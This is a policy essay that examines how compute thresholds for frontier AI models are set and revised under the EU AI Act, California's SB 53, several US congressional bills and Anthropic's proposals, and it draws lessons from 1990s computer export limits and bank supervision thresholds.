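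The Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when it designates a model. They include the number of parameters, the amount and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and tools, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

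The Commission could use this power on the distilled model described earlier, which took about 2 × 10^24 operations, if it matched the leading models on benchmarks. The case would be harder if the model had kept only its teacher's hacking skill, because the Act requires capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and a model that is good only at hacking may not meet that test.

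The Commission can also change the threshold for everyone through a delegated act, a rule the EU's legislators have authorized it to make. It must consult experts from the member states, adopt the text and send it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The change takes effect unless either objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators. As the Center for Data Innovation notes, the Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons for such changes.

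None of these powers seems to have changed the EU's coverage yet. The threshold was still 10^25 in late August 2026, despite the calls to update it. No delegated act amending it or designation of a model below it appears to have become public by early December. Successful rebuttals are harder to rule out, because the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish them.

### California's yearly review

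Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider federal and international thresholds and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify a measure and whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply. The department then reports to the legislature, which doesn't have to act on the report.

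Suppose evaluators show in January 2027 that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can do catastrophic harm. The department includes this finding in its January 2028 report, the legislature passes a bill that summer, and the new threshold takes effect on January 1, 2029, the usual date for a California law passed the year before. If training methods improve sixfold a year, a developer could by then match those models with about 8 × 10^23 operations, far below the new threshold. Legislators could act sooner by not waiting for the report, but then the review would not have contributed to the change.

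In Europe a change takes effect if the legislators stay silent, and in California it fails if they do.

### Fast computers

The United States has moved a computing threshold many times before. In the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, and set a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones.

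| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The military limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years, roughly doubling every year. It still lagged behind the market at times. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a machine the US government classed as a weapon. Under a 1997 law, exporters had to give notice of sales of computers above a certain speed, and the president had to report to Congress and wait 180 days before raising that speed. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

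The measure itself failed next. Congress's audit office concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective, because a buyer could link many slower, uncontrolled machines into a fast one. In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only high-precision arithmetic. The new measure gives the vector processors typical of supercomputers three times the weight of ordinary ones, so that a cluster of office machines is no longer rated like a specialised supercomputer. Its first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops.

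This history supports the advice from Bommasani and colleagues. The table lists five updates to the value, but no value could fix a measure that no longer separated the machines officials cared about from the rest. The 10^26 threshold has a similar weakness now that some leading models fall below it.

Unlike an AI threshold, the export limit on computers faced only upward pressure. A computer of 100,000 MTOPS was as useful for designing weapons in 2002 as in 1995. Officials raised the limit because manufacturers were selling such machines widely, so a licence no longer kept them from many buyers. With AI, growing training runs push the threshold up while better training methods push it down. Wide availability also matters less to a disclosure duty than to an export licence, because a safety report on a model can still be useful when ten similar models are on sale.

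### Banks

In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion if it saw a reason to.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. Its chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold. The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that looser rules and less assertive supervision after the 2018 act had contributed. The old rules might not have saved the bank, because it lost money when interest rates rose, and the Federal Reserve's stress tests at the time mostly covered recessions in which rates fell.

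Congress took eight years to revise a threshold that many people had called too low, and then raised it too far, or at least left a gap that regulators had to use their discretion to fill. The Federal Reserve had the power to treat Silicon Valley Bank more strictly but made little use of it. The European Commission could likewise make little use of its power to designate models below 10^25 operations.

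Bank assets are a much better measure than training compute, though. They change slowly, banks report them every quarter, and the damage from a bank's failure depends heavily on its size. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size in two years, which was extraordinary for a bank but would be slow growth for the compute used in the largest AI training runs. The government also contained the bank's failure over a weekend by guaranteeing deposits, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

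### Bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress start from 10^26 operations but treat changes to the definition very differently. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment on June 4, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same work. An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers hand over code, training data and weights on request (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

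| Bill | Who is covered | How the definition can change |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers of models above 10^26 with over $50 million in yearly revenue; heavier duties above $500 million | A federal official recommends changes to Congress each year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26; heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending | A Commerce Department official may raise the thresholds by regulation |
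| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of models above 10^26 | The Energy Secretary proposes a definition and Congress must approve it |

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* follows California closely. The Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian testing body, would make the recommendations. The transparency rules would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, so the Director would have time for about three reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft, unlike the state laws, sets a minimum revenue for all frontier developers. The hypothetical start-up with $20 million in revenue would therefore have no duties even if it trained its hacking model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

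The FRONTIER Act would place only light requirements on that start-up. A "large" developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. Developers would recalculate both totals every month, so a fast-growing company would move up sooner than under California's calendar-year test. The retailer with $40 billion in revenue and a mediocre model would stay in the lowest tier because it spends too little on AI.

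But a developer has to meet both conditions. A laboratory that spent $5 billion of its investors' money over three years and sold nothing would also stay in the lowest tier, even if it had one of the strongest models in the world for internal use only.

The bill's rule for updates is odder, because it would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them alone. Under the text from the US House of Representatives, each threshold should be set at the level that best captures the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances will often mean that a lower compute threshold fits the goal better. If officials concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that 10^26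 was too high, they could publish that finding, but lowering the threshold would require a new act of Congress.

Higher thresholds would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Since the change can only relieve companies, the delay would keep developers under duties that officials have decided they don't need, without protecting anyone from a sudden burden.

The one-way rule can reasonably be defended because it stops an agency from gradually extending its own authority and assures start-ups that only Congress can add them. The bill would also block states from imposing new duties of the same type on AI developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. That makes the one-way rule riskier, because a state could no longer cover models that the federal threshold missed.

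Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but adopting it would require a joint resolution, which must pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature. The proposal itself would have little more legal force than a recommendation.

### Anthropic's two proposals

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an early outline of possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline is based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and pacing the frontier.

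These principles set out what developers would have to do, and some need a different definition from the others. A risk assessment could apply to any model above a compute threshold. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That requires a definition of "much stronger", which a 10^26 threshold can't provide because two models on the same side of it can differ enormously. An index score would come closer, though its points have no natural unit. Embedded evaluators could improve any definition, because they would see the compute records and internal forecasts that outsiders now have to guess at.

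A bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, though he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

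In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) makes the opposite criticism of the same bill, that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Both criticisms can be right, since a bill can cover many developers and require little of each.

The low threshold is mixed evidence that Anthropic is acting in its own interest. It would probably cover many Anthropic models that fall below California's threshold. But fixed compliance costs burden smaller rivals more, and a weak federal law could spare Anthropic from stronger laws.

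### A definition kept by an expert agency

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with companies. This is the only American proposal that would let experts replace compute as the criterion without returning to Congress. If CAISI published its definition, the proposal would also avoid the secrecy of the current executive order, under which the NSA Director sets a classified threshold.

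CAISI would need good information, and most of it belongs to the companies. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for the agency from 2027 to 2029, which could pay for serious testing. But when a company gives CAISI information voluntarily, the draft would bar governments from using it to regulate the activity it concerns. Lawyers could argue over whether CAISI may use a company's test results to write a definition that covers that company. Without this limit, though, companies might stop volunteering their results.

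The draft would also let CAISI charge fees to large developers to recover its costs. CAISI, which advises on who counts as a large developer, would then depend on those developers for part of its budget. The cap on fees reduces its incentive to add companies for revenue, but it might still hesitate to offend the ones that already pay.

### Influence, appeals and speed

Political influence is easiest to exert on decisions about single models. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a rival his family had invested in. A general threshold makes such favoritism harder, but still possible when so few companies are at the frontier. Suppose five developers had spent $12 billion, $20 billion, $40 billion, $60 billion and $80 billion on AI over three years. Raising the FRONTIER Act's top spending threshold from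 $10 billion to $15 billion would put only the $12 billion developer below it. The Under Secretary would have to invite public comment and publish the reasons, so rivals would know about the change in advance. But the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill doesn't require the Senate to approve the appointment.

Developers in the EU have the strongest rights to contest coverage, since they can rebut the presumption, ask for reassessment of a designation and challenge the Commission's decisions in court. The FRONTIER Act has no procedure for exempting a harmless model above 10^26. Its strongest protections for developers apply to emergency orders, which the Secretary could use to suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer could also demand a quick hearing,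 where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

Trahan's office describes these orders as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on such grounds. A model just below 10^26 isn't a frontier model under the bill, so officials might still restrict it without the same hearing by using other powers, such as the export controls they used in June. Coverage would then give a developer legal protection as well as paperwork.

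Lowering a threshold that is too high is more urgent than raising one that is too low, because a dangerous model may be impossible to recall by the time someone lowers the threshold. A threshold that is too low makes companies write unnecessary reports until someone raises it. Yet the FRONTIER Act provides the quicker, administrative route for raising the threshold rather than lowering it.

Congress can't copy the EU's solution, in which either legislative body can veto the regulator's change. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress could achieve a similar effect by letting an agency lower the threshold by regulation, with public reasons and a right to challenge them in court, and having the change expire after 18 months unless Congress wrote it into law. Companies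 would have less certainty than under the FRONTIER Act, but a threshold mistakenly set too low would lapse without a repeal.
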